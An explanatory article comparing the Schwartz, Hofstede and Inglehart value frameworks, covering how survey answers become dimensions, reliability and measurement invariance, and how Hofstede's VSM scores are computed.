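# Schwartz, Hofstede and Inglehart compared: what the main value inventories measure and how far they have been tested against each other

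## What is a value inventory, and how do survey answers become dimensions?

A value inventory is a questionnaire that measures a fixed list of values or value dimensions. Social scientists use inventories to compare what people or whole societies consider important. Shalom Schwartz, Geert Hofstede and Ronald Inglehart built the three best known. Each inventory is part of a value framework, which also includes a theory of which values exist and how they relate. In all three frameworks, a dimension is an axis between two opposed poles, on which researchers place people or countries.

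Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, arranged ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. His work belongs to psychology and also includes a separate set of dimensions for comparing countries. Hofstede, who ran employee surveys at IBM, scored countries on four dimensions and later six, including individualism versus collectivism. According to *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture* (Beugelsdijk and Welzel, 2018), his framework dominates cross-cultural psychology and international management. Inglehart, a political scientist, placed countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and one from survival to self-expression. Sociologists and political scientists mostly use his framework.

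### Values, attitudes, norms and practices

A value, as Schwartz describes it in *Basic Human Values*, is a desirable goal that applies across situations and guides the choices of a person or a society. He adds that people rank their values. Two people may both care about security and adventure, and differ only in which they put first when the two conflict.

Tradition is a value in this sense. A person who values tradition may object to shops opening on Sundays. That objection is an attitude, a view for or against one particular thing. If neighbours expect each other to rest on Sundays, their shared expectation is a norm. Sunday churchgoing is a practice, which a visitor can observe. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, Hofstede counts symbols, heroes and rituals as practices. He places values at a deeper level, where researchers can only infer them from what people do, including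 how they fill in questionnaires. *Values* (2015) notes that groups as well as individuals can have values, but that scholars seldom speak of a group's attitudes.

According to the human values chapter of the European Social Survey (2023), survey researchers usually measure values with sets of attitude questions about religion, morality, politics or work, partly because they have lacked a comprehensive theory of basic motivations. Of the three inventories, only Schwartz's consists entirely of values. Hofstede's includes a question about the respondent's health, and Inglehart's draws on opinions about matters such as abortion.

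The blurring matters when researchers use the scores to explain something else. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people completed a Schwartz values scale and also rated their agreement with the statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz found that people who prioritized conformity and tradition tended to agree less, while those who prioritized hedonism or universalism (concern for all people and for nature) tended to agree more. He could report this as a finding because the values scale contained nothing about homosexuality. Inglehart's self-expression pole includes tolerance of gay people, so a researcher who used it to explain the same attitude would partly be correlating the attitude with itself.

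### From answers to country averages

A value inventory consists of items, which are single questions or statements that respondents rate. According to the Geert Hofstede exhibition, Hofstede's team at IBM began with interviews and turned them into about 150 questions about salary, job security, relations with bosses and similar matters, with answers from 1 to 5. Respondents to the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) rate 56 briefly described values, such as freedom or social power, by how important each is as a guiding principle in their lives.

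A psychologist would normally look next for patterns across individuals. Hofstede tried this first and, by his own account, struggled for a long time before he found that the IBM answers made much more sense as country averages. He explained that secretaries answered differently from engineers, but the countries ranked in the same order whichever occupation he used, so the answers in both reflected something about the country.

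Averaging answers by country greatly reduces the number of cases. Smith (2002), in *Levels of Analysis in Cross-Cultural Psychology*, points out that Hofstede's 117,000 respondents became 53 cases, one for each nation or region; the first book, in 1980, had 40. A correlation between two items across countries therefore rests on a few dozen points, however many questionnaires went into each average, and a handful of unusual countries can change it.

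Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, argue that a national average of opinions is as legitimate a measure as income per head or the fertility rate, which are also averages over individuals. Their stronger evidence is that countries differ from one another on Inglehart's two axes far more than people differ within them. Most nationalities lie at least one or two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the Italians, who are near the middle. They also compared two separate survey programmes in 22 societies and found that the share of people who never attend religious services correlated at 0.97 (1 would be a perfect linear match). The ranking of countries is therefore repeatable, but such a correlation cannot rule out a national habit of answering, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out, since people would carry that habit into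 both surveys.

### Two levels, two answers

Individual-level analysis compares persons, while country-level analysis compares national averages. The second is not necessarily a coarser version of the first, as a toy case shows.

Country A has two inhabitants, who answer two survey items. One scores 1 on the first item and 3 on the second, and the other scores 3 and 1. Country B also has two inhabitants, one scoring 3 and 5 and the other 5 and 3. Within each country, the person who scores higher on the first item scores lower on the second, so the items are perfectly negatively correlated. But both items average 2 in Country A and 4 in Country B, so across countries they rise together. When all four people are pooled, the correlation is zero.

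All of these results are correct, but they are answers to different questions. Real data can show the same pattern. Smith reports that in Schwartz's surveys, people who treat authority as a guiding principle tend not to treat humility as one, yet nations that endorse authority strongly also endorse humility strongly. He attributes this to some cultures having interlocking roles that call for both. Hofstede similarly writes that individuals in a society often supplement each other.

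The ecological fallacy is assuming, without checking, that a result found at one level also holds at the other. Smith gives the example of a researcher who reads that Latin American nations score high on power distance (roughly, acceptance of unequal power) and predicts that, within a sample of employees, those with authoritarian attitudes will be the most satisfied. The national scores don't support that prediction. Inglehart and Welzel stress, however, that the faulty inference does not invalidate the national averages themselves.

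### From correlations to a named dimension

The researcher then correlates the country averages for each item with those for every other item. The resulting table is too large to read, so factor analysis is used to replace many correlated answers with a few underlying dimensions. Suppose that countries where people find religion very important also show more national pride and more deference to authority. One score per country could then replace all three answers with little loss of information. That score is a factor, a weighted combination of items, and an item's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. In the most common procedure, the first factor accounts for as much of the variation between countries as a single factor can, the second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and the researcher decides how many factors to keep.

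Reports of factor analyses usually state how much of the variance (the total variation in the answers) the chosen factors account for. This figure depends heavily on which items are analysed. According to Inglehart and Welzel, Inglehart's two dimensions account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries in ten selected indicators. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) puts the share at just over half for a broader set of more than twenty variables. Neither number measures how much of a culture the two dimensions capture, because nobody has a complete list of items that would cover a culture.

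Schwartz instead used multidimensional scaling, which draws items as points on a map, with similar items close together, much as one could redraw a map of towns from a table of the distances between them. The map has no meaningful axes. Schwartz looked for regions on it and checked whether the items that his theory assigned to one value fell into the same region. He therefore assigned items to values before making the map, while Hofstede and Inglehart interpreted most of their dimensions after the computer had grouped the items.

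The researcher chooses a dimension's name as the last step. In the IBM data, one cluster contrasted questions about salary and prestige with questions about trust. Although it contained no questions on gender roles, Hofstede called it masculinity versus femininity because, as the Geert Hofstede exhibition explains, it was the only dimension on which men consistently scored higher than women. Another researcher might have called it competitiveness. Other choices are harder to see. For example, Hofstede did not state the exact formulas for his individualism and masculinity indices, so Fujita (2002) had to reconstruct them in *The Reproduction of Hofstede Model*.

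Even the direction of the axes is partly a choice. Rotation means turning the axes of a factor solution, which changes the names of the dimensions and the countries' scores but not the distances between countries. If the two toy countries' averages are plotted on a map, with A at (2, 2) and B at (4, 4), they differ by two points on each axis. After the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the first axis runs through both countries, so A scores about 2.8 and B about 5.7 on it, and both score zero on the second. The countries are still about 2.8 apart, but a researcher using the rotated axes would report a difference on one dimension instead of two.

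Researchers usually pick the rotation that makes the factors easiest to interpret, for instance one in which each item loads strongly on a single axis. This convention is sensible, but it does not make the chosen axes more correct than others. *Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) concludes that there is no right or wrong placement. Two frameworks can therefore have almost no labels in common and still describe the same arrangement of countries. Hofstede compared the social world to a cake that one can cut in different ways for different purposes.

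### Can the scores bear a comparison?

Two technical checks come up whenever researchers compare inventories. The first is reliability, or how consistently the items of one scale measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. For a scale of *k* items,

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If respondents who give high answers to one item also tend to give high answers to the others, the totals spread widely and alpha approaches 1. Alpha is near 0 if the items are unrelated. Many researchers treat about 0.7 as the minimum acceptable value.

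Alpha also depends on the level of analysis. In the toy case, the two-item scale has an alpha of 0 across the four people but 1 across the two country averages, so the same questions can be unreliable for comparing individuals and reliable for comparing countries. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) gave several inventories to 271 university students and left Hofstede's and Inglehart's out of the main analysis because of low reliability. This is evidence against using those scales on individual students, but much weaker evidence against using them to compare nations, which is what Hofstede designed his for.

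The other check is measurement invariance, the condition that a scale works the same way in different groups, so that researchers can compare their scores. One can picture each answer as a starting point, plus a slope multiplied by the strength of the person's value, plus some noise. The slope is the loading again. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* distinguishes three levels:

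- Configural invariance: the same items belong to the same value in every group.
- Metric invariance: the slopes are equal too. Researchers may then compare how a value relates to other things, such as age or voting, across groups.
- Scalar invariance: the starting points are equal as well. Only then may they compare the groups' averages.

If a translator renders "wealth" with a word that sounds greedy, and everyone in that country rates the item one point lower as a result, the national average drops even though nobody's values are different. The slope relating the underlying value to the rating stays the same, so metric invariance holds, but the starting point has moved, so scalar invariance fails. This is a problem for maps of national cultures, because they are built from country averages.

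Schwartz dealt with part of this problem before computing country scores. He analysed each country separately to see which values kept the same neighbours everywhere, and used only those values in the scores. This checks whether a value has the same meaning across countries, but it can miss cases where people in one country rate a value a point too low.

### The three original datasets

The frameworks also drew on different groups of people. Hofstede's respondents all worked for IBM, which holds many things constant but leaves out farmers, pensioners and the unemployed. Schwartz relied mainly on schoolteachers and university students. Inglehart used the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey with national samples of the general public. The IBM surveys are roughly two decades older than the other two datasets. If a country ranks differently in two frameworks, the cause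 may be a difference in theory, but it may equally be a difference in who was surveyed, when, and with which questions.

The table gives the data used to derive the first country-level dimensions. Schwartz had identified his ten individual-level values slightly earlier, using 40 samples from 20 countries.

| | Hofstede | Schwartz | Inglehart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | IBM employees | Schoolteachers and university students | National samples of the general public |
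| Years | 1967–1973 | 1988–1992 | 1990–1991 |
| Countries | 40 | 38 | 43 |
| Kind of items | Work goals, satisfaction, perceptions and beliefs | Ratings of abstract values as guiding principles | Beliefs, attitudes and goals concerning religion, family, politics and work |
| Method | Factor analysis of country averages | Multidimensional scaling of country averages | Factor analysis of country averages |
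| Dimensions | 4 (one factor split in two) | 3 (with seven value orientations at their poles) | 2 |

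## What does Schwartz's framework measure?

Schwartz's framework measures which broad goals people prioritize. It grew out of a questionnaire by Milton Rokeach, an American psychologist who asked people to rank two lists of 18 values each. One list contained end states, such as salvation and a world at peace, and the other contained ways of behaving, such as being honest or logical. Schwartz (1994) reports in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* that Rokeach gathered values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then kept the 36 that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another.

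This gave him a varied list, but no theory of how its values relate. A researcher who found that religious people rank obedience highly had no grounds for predicting where they would rank an exciting life. Rokeach suspected that some kinds of values oppose each other, but later researchers who sorted values into factors treated the factors as independent. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, points out that the list also left out tradition and power. He wanted to derive a list from a theory that also predicted which values conflict.

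### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz starts from three requirements that he considers universal: people have biological needs, they have to coordinate with each other, and their groups have to survive. In his view, people use values to talk about these requirements as goals. Conformity, for instance, helps with coordination and group survival, because people who acted on every impulse would hurt others. This reasoning makes it plausible that people everywhere recognize the same values, but it doesn't determine how many there are. Schwartz settled on ten, and later on 19.

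| Value | Central goal | Parts in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Personal; societal |
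| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Tolerance; concern; nature |

The table lists the values in their order around a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition further from the centre. Neighbouring values are compatible, so a single action can serve both. Someone who competes for a promotion, for example, pursues both achievement and power. Values on opposite sides conflict, so the same person will find it harder to act on benevolence by helping a struggling colleague. Schwartz adds that people do pursue competing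 values, such as achievement and benevolence, but through different acts and at different times.

Two axes summarise the circle. On the first, openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition). On the second, self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz also groups the same values by whether their focus is personal or social, and by whether they express growth or protect against anxiety.

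The circle also yields a prediction that Rokeach's list could not. If an outside variable correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations should fall step by step in both directions around the circle. In a national sample of 5,867 Italians, the correlations with age came close to this pattern. They fell from 0.26 for tradition to 0.14 for benevolence, 0.13 for universalism, −0.16 for self-direction, −0.29 for stimulation and −0.35 for hedonism, then rose to −0.24 for achievement, −0.07 for power and 0.24 for security.

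Schwartz tested the circle on 97 samples from 44 countries, mostly of schoolteachers and students, and mapped the SVS items separately for each sample. Each of the ten values had its own region of the map in only 29 percent of the samples. In 84 percent, each value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour on the circle. The two axes appeared more consistently, with openness versus conservation found in 96 of the 97 samples and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence in 94.

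He then counted how many swaps of neighbouring regions would turn the observed order into the predicted one. The median was 1.7, and all but one sample needed fewer than 7, the point at which the observed order becomes hard to tell from a random one. Samples from Western countries fitted somewhat better than those from East Asia and South America.

An analyst has some freedom in drawing the boundaries of a region, since Schwartz accepted a region if at least 70 percent of its items fitted the value. But the maps still contradicted his ideas twice. He moved tradition because the data didn't fit its original position, and he dropped a possible eleventh value, spirituality, because it formed a region in only 42 percent of the samples, even after he relaxed the criterion. Whether the list is complete is harder to test. Researchers in several countries added values they thought were missing, and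 nearly all of these fell into the region of an existing value, though Schwartz doesn't regard this as proof that the list is complete.

### From ten values to 19

Schwartz had always described the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, and called his own division of it arbitrary. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) acted on this by dividing it more finely. They had evidence that the broad values hid useful differences. For example, when they split self-direction in older data, independence of thought accounted for all of its known association with the personality trait of openness, and independence of action for none. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued a stable society tended to see immigration as harmful, but how much people valued their own safety made no difference.

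The team looked for distinct parts in each value's definition, then checked whether those parts also separated in existing data, including maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. Stimulation stayed whole because excitement, novelty and challenge did not separate. The final version has 19 values. Six of the original ten were split into 13, four stayed whole, and two new ones were added on the borders. Face, which means protecting one's public image, lies between power and security, and humility lies between conservation and self-transcendence. A first test with 6,059 people in ten countries supported the distinctions. Researchers who need less detail can combine the 19 into the original ten or into the four poles of the axes.

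### How the questionnaires ask

Respondents to the SVS rate each value from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Before rating each list, they pick the most and least important values on it, which gives them reference points for rating the others. Schwartz preferred rating to Rokeach's ranking because ranking makes people choose between values they consider equally important or may find incomparable, such as health and social order. Ranking also can't show that someone rejects a value. He also thought rating was closer to how people make choices, though Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagreed.

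Adolescents and people with little schooling struggled with the abstract words of the SVS. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) therefore uses descriptions of people. One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich", and respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Women receive a female version, and the word "value" never appears. Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, rather than how similar they are to the person, because Schwartz wanted them to focus on the one goal in the description. His team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

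The two methods agree fairly well, though better for groups than for individuals. When Israeli students completed both questionnaires, the correlation between their two scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 (conformity) to 0.70 (stimulation). Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the other questionnaire than with any other value there. For conformity, though, students' scores on one questionnaire account for only about a fifth of the variance in their scores on the other. The group's average ratings of the ten values correlated at 0.95 between the two questionnaires.

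*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the SVS with three versions of the PVQ. The European Social Survey uses the 21-item version, and the PVQ-RR, the revised version, measures the 19 values.

| | SVS | PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 21 | 40 | 57 |
| Usual time in minutes | 10–20 | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
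| Average alpha for the ten values | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Share of samples in which all ten values separated on the map | 30% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

The good result for the PVQ-21 in the last row partly reflects its samples, which all had more than 1,000 respondents and came from relatively developed countries. Most samples for the other questionnaires had 150 to 300 respondents, and larger samples give clearer maps. *Testing Schwartz's Model of Cultural Value Orientations in Europe* (Dülmer, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) reports that factor analysis separates only seven values in the same 21 items, because power correlates too strongly with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. Factor analysis is the stricter test here, since two values count as separate on a map if a line can be drawn between their items, even when their scores are almost interchangeable.

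### Why researchers centre the scores

Some people rate nearly every value as important, while others stay near the middle of the scale. Researchers can remove this difference by centring, which means subtracting each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Suppose that Ana and Ben each rate four values from 1 to 6.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
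| Ana, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben both put benevolence first and power last, by the same margins, and their centred scores are identical. Ana's raw score for power, however, is twice Ben's and equals his raw score for benevolence, which makes her appear to care more about power than he does.

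If Ana really is more committed to all four values than Ben, centring removes that difference too. Schwartz accepts this loss because he thinks attitudes and behaviour depend on trade-offs between values, so only their relative importance matters. Centring therefore restores some of the focus on relative importance that Rokeach got from ranking.

Centring also makes each person's scores add up to zero, so one cannot rise unless another falls. If ten centred scores all have the same spread, the average correlation between them has to be −1/9, or about −0.11, whatever people answered. A weak negative correlation between two centred values is therefore not evidence that they conflict. When researchers relate values to something else, such as age, Schwartz more often recommends leaving the scores uncentred and controlling for each person's mean in the analysis.

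### The PVQ-RR in 49 cultural groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) ran the largest check of the 19-value questionnaire, collecting data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups with 32 language versions of the questionnaire. Most samples were convenience samples, which local researchers had recruited for their own studies.

Each of the 19 values has only three items, so Schwartz and Cieciuch set the minimum acceptable alpha at 0.60 instead of the more common 0.70. Fifteen values met this minimum in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction of thought met it in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only 4. Humility's alpha averaged 0.47, and Schwartz and Cieciuch suspect that no set of similar items could capture this value, because it belongs half to conservation and half to self-transcendence. The alphas for the four broad values at the poles of the axes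 exceeded 0.70 in every group.

They tested invariance separately for each broad value:

- Self-transcendence, openness to change and conservation reached configural and metric invariance across all 49 groups.
- Self-enhancement reached neither at first. After the researchers allowed for the similar wording of two pairs of items, it met the configural standard and came close to the metric one.
- None of the four reached scalar invariance.

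Self-enhancement was a problem because people in many groups hardly distinguished achievement from the two kinds of power. This was more common in less developed countries, and Schwartz and Cieciuch speculate that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where life is precarious. In the combined data, all 19 values appeared around the circle in exactly the predicted order, although the maps for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it on one of the two dimensions.

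Researchers can use these data to test whether older people value tradition more in both Poland and Peru, but not to show that Poles value tradition more than Peruvians. Schwartz and Cieciuch had expected scalar invariance to fail, as it usually does with so many groups, and declined to publish national norms.

### Seven orientations for comparing countries

Schwartz uses a separate theory to compare whole societies. It treats culture as a pressure on people from outside, through customs, institutions and the expectations of others. Hofstede called culture the programming of the mind, whereas Schwartz calls it the programmer. As Dülmer and colleagues explain, he derived the orientations from three problems that every society has to solve, and each problem gives one dimension:

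- Embeddedness versus autonomy concerns the boundary between person and group. Embedded cultures expect people to find meaning in shared traditions and loyalties, while autonomous ones encourage them to follow their own ideas (intellectual autonomy) or to seek pleasure and excitement (affective autonomy).
- Hierarchy versus egalitarianism concerns how people come to cooperate. In hierarchical cultures they accept unequal roles and the duties attached to them. In egalitarian cultures they see each other as equals and help voluntarily.
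- Mastery versus harmony concerns the use of natural and human resources. Cultures of mastery encourage people to change the world around them, and cultures of harmony encourage them to fit into it.

These seven orientations form their own circle, in which hierarchy, for example, is between embeddedness and mastery. To score a country, a researcher averages each item across respondents, then averages the items for each orientation. Averaging is meant to cancel out personal differences and leave the shared pressure of the culture.

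Some items measure different values in the two theories. Humility helps to measure tradition in a person but hierarchy in a country, which fits the pattern Smith described. Wisdom helps to measure universalism in a person and embeddedness in a country.

Dülmer and colleagues tested the seven orientations on European Social Survey data from 361,269 people in 39 countries and regions, mostly from 2004 to 2014. To examine both of Schwartz's theories at once, they used a form of factor analysis that divides each answer into a national average and a person's deviation from it. They could distinguish only five orientations. Intellectual autonomy merged with affective autonomy, a minor problem since both are kinds of autonomy. The merger of hierarchy with mastery is more serious because they belong to different dimensions. Even after the mergers, embeddedness correlated at 0.91 with the combined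 hierarchy and mastery factor, and autonomy at 0.85 with egalitarianism.

The orientations followed the predicted circle, except for harmony, which was measured by a single item about caring for nature. The overall fit was acceptable but not good, and only after the researchers added seven extra links between items and orientations. They also checked the scores against national statistics. Embeddedness was higher in less developed countries (a correlation of −0.69 with the Human Development Index), as the theory predicts, but autonomy was barely related to development (0.16). Dülmer and colleagues conclude that the survey may not measure autonomy adequately.

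Their data had only 21 items and came mostly from European countries, so this is a test of a short questionnaire as much as of the theory. The original scores came from the longer SVS and more varied countries. But many researchers use the European Social Survey because it is free and representative, and they should not treat its seven scores as seven separate findings. Another complaint is that the country-level dimensions miss a contrast between East Asia and Latin America.

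### A ranking that most societies share

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used SVS data from 63 nations to look for similarities between countries, rather than the differences researchers usually look for. In representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, people on average rated benevolence highest, followed by self-direction and universalism. Security, conformity, achievement and hedonism came next, and stimulation, tradition and power came last. Each nation's mean ratings correlated with those of the others at 0.92 on average. Teachers in 56 nations and students in 54 gave almost the same results. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports a similar order in most groups across 82 countries. In the PVQ-RR data, benevolence again came first and power last.

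The failure of scalar invariance weakens this finding less than one might expect. A poor translation of "wealth" would lower power's rank in a country as well as its average score, but the gap between the highest and lowest values is large. In the PVQ-RR data, the typical centred score was about 0.8 for caring and −1.4 for dominance, on a six-point scale. A translation error could easily reorder hedonism and achievement, but only a huge one would lift dominance above caring.

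Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the ranking reflects what groups need. A group falls apart without cooperation among people who are close, so parents everywhere teach helpfulness and honesty early. It also needs people who work and solve problems, and it has to let them satisfy some of their own desires. Schwartz and Bardi offer this explanation tentatively, since their data show the ranking but not its cause.

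The clearest exceptions were black African samples, in which conformity ranked first and self-direction unusually low. African teachers' ratings still correlated at 0.80 with the general pattern, but students' ratings correlated at only 0.73. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaire, because the SVS worked poorly in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, where several values did not separate. But the other African samples gave the same unusual order, so Schwartz and Bardi think the order is real.

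Results from a single country are easy to misread because countries tend to rank the values similarly. If Swedes put benevolence first in a survey, they share that priority with people almost everywhere. Schwartz and Bardi therefore recommend comparing each group with the international average. Even small departures from that average can be meaningful. The teachers' and students' averages correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values, with students higher on hedonism and stimulation and teachers higher on security and tradition.

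### Objections and replies

Critics often complain of low reliability, especially in the shorter questionnaires. Schwartz replies that he chose items to cover different sides of a value rather than repeat one idea. The power items, for instance, concern both wealth and authority, so people may answer them differently. He also points out that when students completed the PVQ twice, two to six weeks apart, their scores correlated at between 0.62 and 0.88. This is a fair defence of the scores' stability. But if a broad power score predicts something, a researcher still can't tell whether wealth or authority is responsible, which is one reason to use the 19 values.

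The shared ranking might also depend on which items the survey included. To check, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items in half 20 times and compared the ratings from the two halves. After a correction for length, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.82 on average. The broad order therefore stays the same when the items change, though in some splits a value moved by two places.

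A more basic worry is that people may only claim to hold values such as honesty. Schwartz answers that his scores are related to behaviour, including voting and choice of university subject. He also cites studies in Finland and Israel in which people who tended to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important than other people did. Those studies compared individuals, so they couldn't detect an exaggeration that everyone shares. If people everywhere overstate how much they value benevolence by a similar amount, comparisons between people would still hold, but the worldwide ranking would partly describe what people think they ought to value. Schwartz and Bardi come close to granting this when they write that explaining the ranking means explaining why some values are more socially desirable than others.

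## What do Hofstede's dimensions and the GLOBE study measure?

Schwartz wrote his questionnaires to measure values, whereas Hofstede reused answers that IBM had collected for its own purposes. Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed staff in 72 countries about their jobs and managers, and years later Hofstede looked for national differences in the answers. His dimensions therefore depend on what IBM happened to ask, and many of the disputes about them concern whether they exist outside the company. GLOBE, a study of managers in 62 societies, began in the 1990s from Hofstede's dimensions but used new questions to measure them.

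### From staff surveys to four dimensions

Hofstede compared the same seven occupational groups, two of them managerial, in every country. Because he worked with country averages, he could combine questions that had no obvious psychological connection. *What did GLOBE really measure?* (Hofstede, 2006) describes the questions behind each index.

Hofstede combined three questions into his power distance index: which style of decision-making employees preferred in a boss, which style their own boss had, and, for non-managers, whether employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. The answers correlated across countries but not across individuals, so someone who preferred a directive boss was no more likely to have one. Hofstede interpreted the index as the amount of inequality between boss and subordinate that people in a country both expect and accept.

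Uncertainty avoidance also came from three questions, about whether an employee should ever break company rules, whether the respondent planned to stay with the company for more than five years, and how much stress the respondent felt at work. Individuals who planned to stay tended to report less stress, but average stress was higher in countries where more people planned to stay. Hofstede explained this by treating the two answers as alternative reactions to living in an anxious society, where some people cling to their jobs and others feel tense.

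The other two dimensions came from employees' ratings of how important 14 work goals would be in an ideal job. Hofstede scored each goal relative to the others, much as Schwartz centres his ratings, and a factor analysis of the country averages produced two independent factors. The first contrasted personal time and freedom with training, good physical conditions and the use of one's skills. Hofstede called it individualism versus collectivism, because the first group of goals makes a person independent of the company, while the company provides the second. The other factor, masculinity versus femininity, set earnings, recognition, advancement and challenge against good relations with managers and colleagues and living in a desirable area.

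Hofstede, however, derived his four dimensions from three factors. When he analysed the questions together, power distance and individualism came out as opposite ends of a single factor, which he split in two. He had two respectable reasons for doing so. Rich countries tend to be individualist and low in power distance, and the correlation between the two indices almost disappears once national wealth is held constant. He also thought that inequality and the ties between people were different problems for a society to solve.

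### Two later additions

In 1980 Hofstede met Michael Harris Bond, a psychologist working in Hong Kong who had given Rokeach's value survey to students in nine countries. Hofstede recalls that he suggested Bond reanalyse the data by country, and that Bond found four dimensions, each correlated with one of the IBM dimensions. They were pleased, but wondered whether they had found similar things because both were Western.

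Bond and Chinese colleagues wrote the Chinese Value Survey, and collaborators gave it to 50 male and 50 female students in each of 23 countries. The team published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection. Three of the survey's four dimensions correlated with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. The fourth set perseverance and thrift against personal stability, respect for tradition and the return of favours. It was related to economic growth, and in 1991 Hofstede added it to his model as long-term versus short-term orientation.

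Nothing in the Chinese data matched uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede argued that this was because the questionnaire had no relevant questions, just as IBM's had none about thrift. This is plausible, but the one replication designed outside the West still gave uncertainty avoidance no support.

Michael Minkov derived the sixth dimension, indulgence versus restraint, from World Values Survey questions about happiness, freedom and leisure. Hofstede adopted it in 2010 and also replaced his long-term orientation scores with ones Minkov had calculated from the same survey, which covered more than 90 countries. The published model therefore combines four dimensions based on surveys of IBM employees around 1970 with two based on much later surveys of the general public.

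The definitions below follow *The 6-D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's official website. The sample questions are shortened from Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

| Dimension | Meaning of a high score | Sample question | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept unequal power | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | Often |
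| Individualism | People feel independent rather than parts of a larger whole | How important is interesting work? | Important |
| Masculinity | Society endorses toughness and competition, and expects men in particular to be tough | How important is recognition for good performance? | Important |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel anxious about the unknown and want fixed habits | How often do you feel nervous or tense? | Often |
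| Long-term orientation | People see the world as changing and prepare for the future | How important is thrift? | Important |
| Indulgence | People feel free to follow their impulses and enjoy life | Are you a happy person? | Usually or always |

The definitions are much broader than the questions and sometimes fit them poorly. For instance, according to the website, uncertainty avoidance has nothing to do with following rules, yet one of the four questions used to measure it is whether employees may break their organization's rules.

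### How the VSM turns answers into scores

The Values Survey Module (VSM) is a set of questions that other researchers can add to their own surveys to measure Hofstede's dimensions. He first published it in 1980 and revised it in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The current version has 24 questions on values, four for each dimension. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, a study that gave the questionnaire to language models, reproduce the formulas from its manual. The one for the power distance index is

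PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C,

where C is a constant and the other symbols are a country's average answers to four questions:

- m07: the importance of being consulted by one's boss, from 1 (utmost) to 5 (very little or none).
- m02: the importance of having a boss one can respect, on the same scale.
- m20: how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, from 1 (never) to 5 (always).
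- m23: whether organizations should avoid giving anyone two bosses, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).

A country scores high if its people care little about being consulted but a lot about respecting the boss, often see subordinates afraid, and object to having two bosses. Here are invented averages for two countries:

| | m07 | m02 | m20 | m23 | 35(m07 − m02) | 25(m20 − m23) | Sum without C |
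|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Country B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | −7 | −15 | −22 |

Country A is 80 points above Country B. To get final scores, the researcher still has to choose C. *CulFiT* (2025), another paper on language models, gives two ways to do so: fit the scores between 0 and 100, or anchor them to Hofstede's older data. (Its masculinity formula has a weight of 25 where Luther and Brown have 35, so researchers should copy the formulas from the manual itself.)

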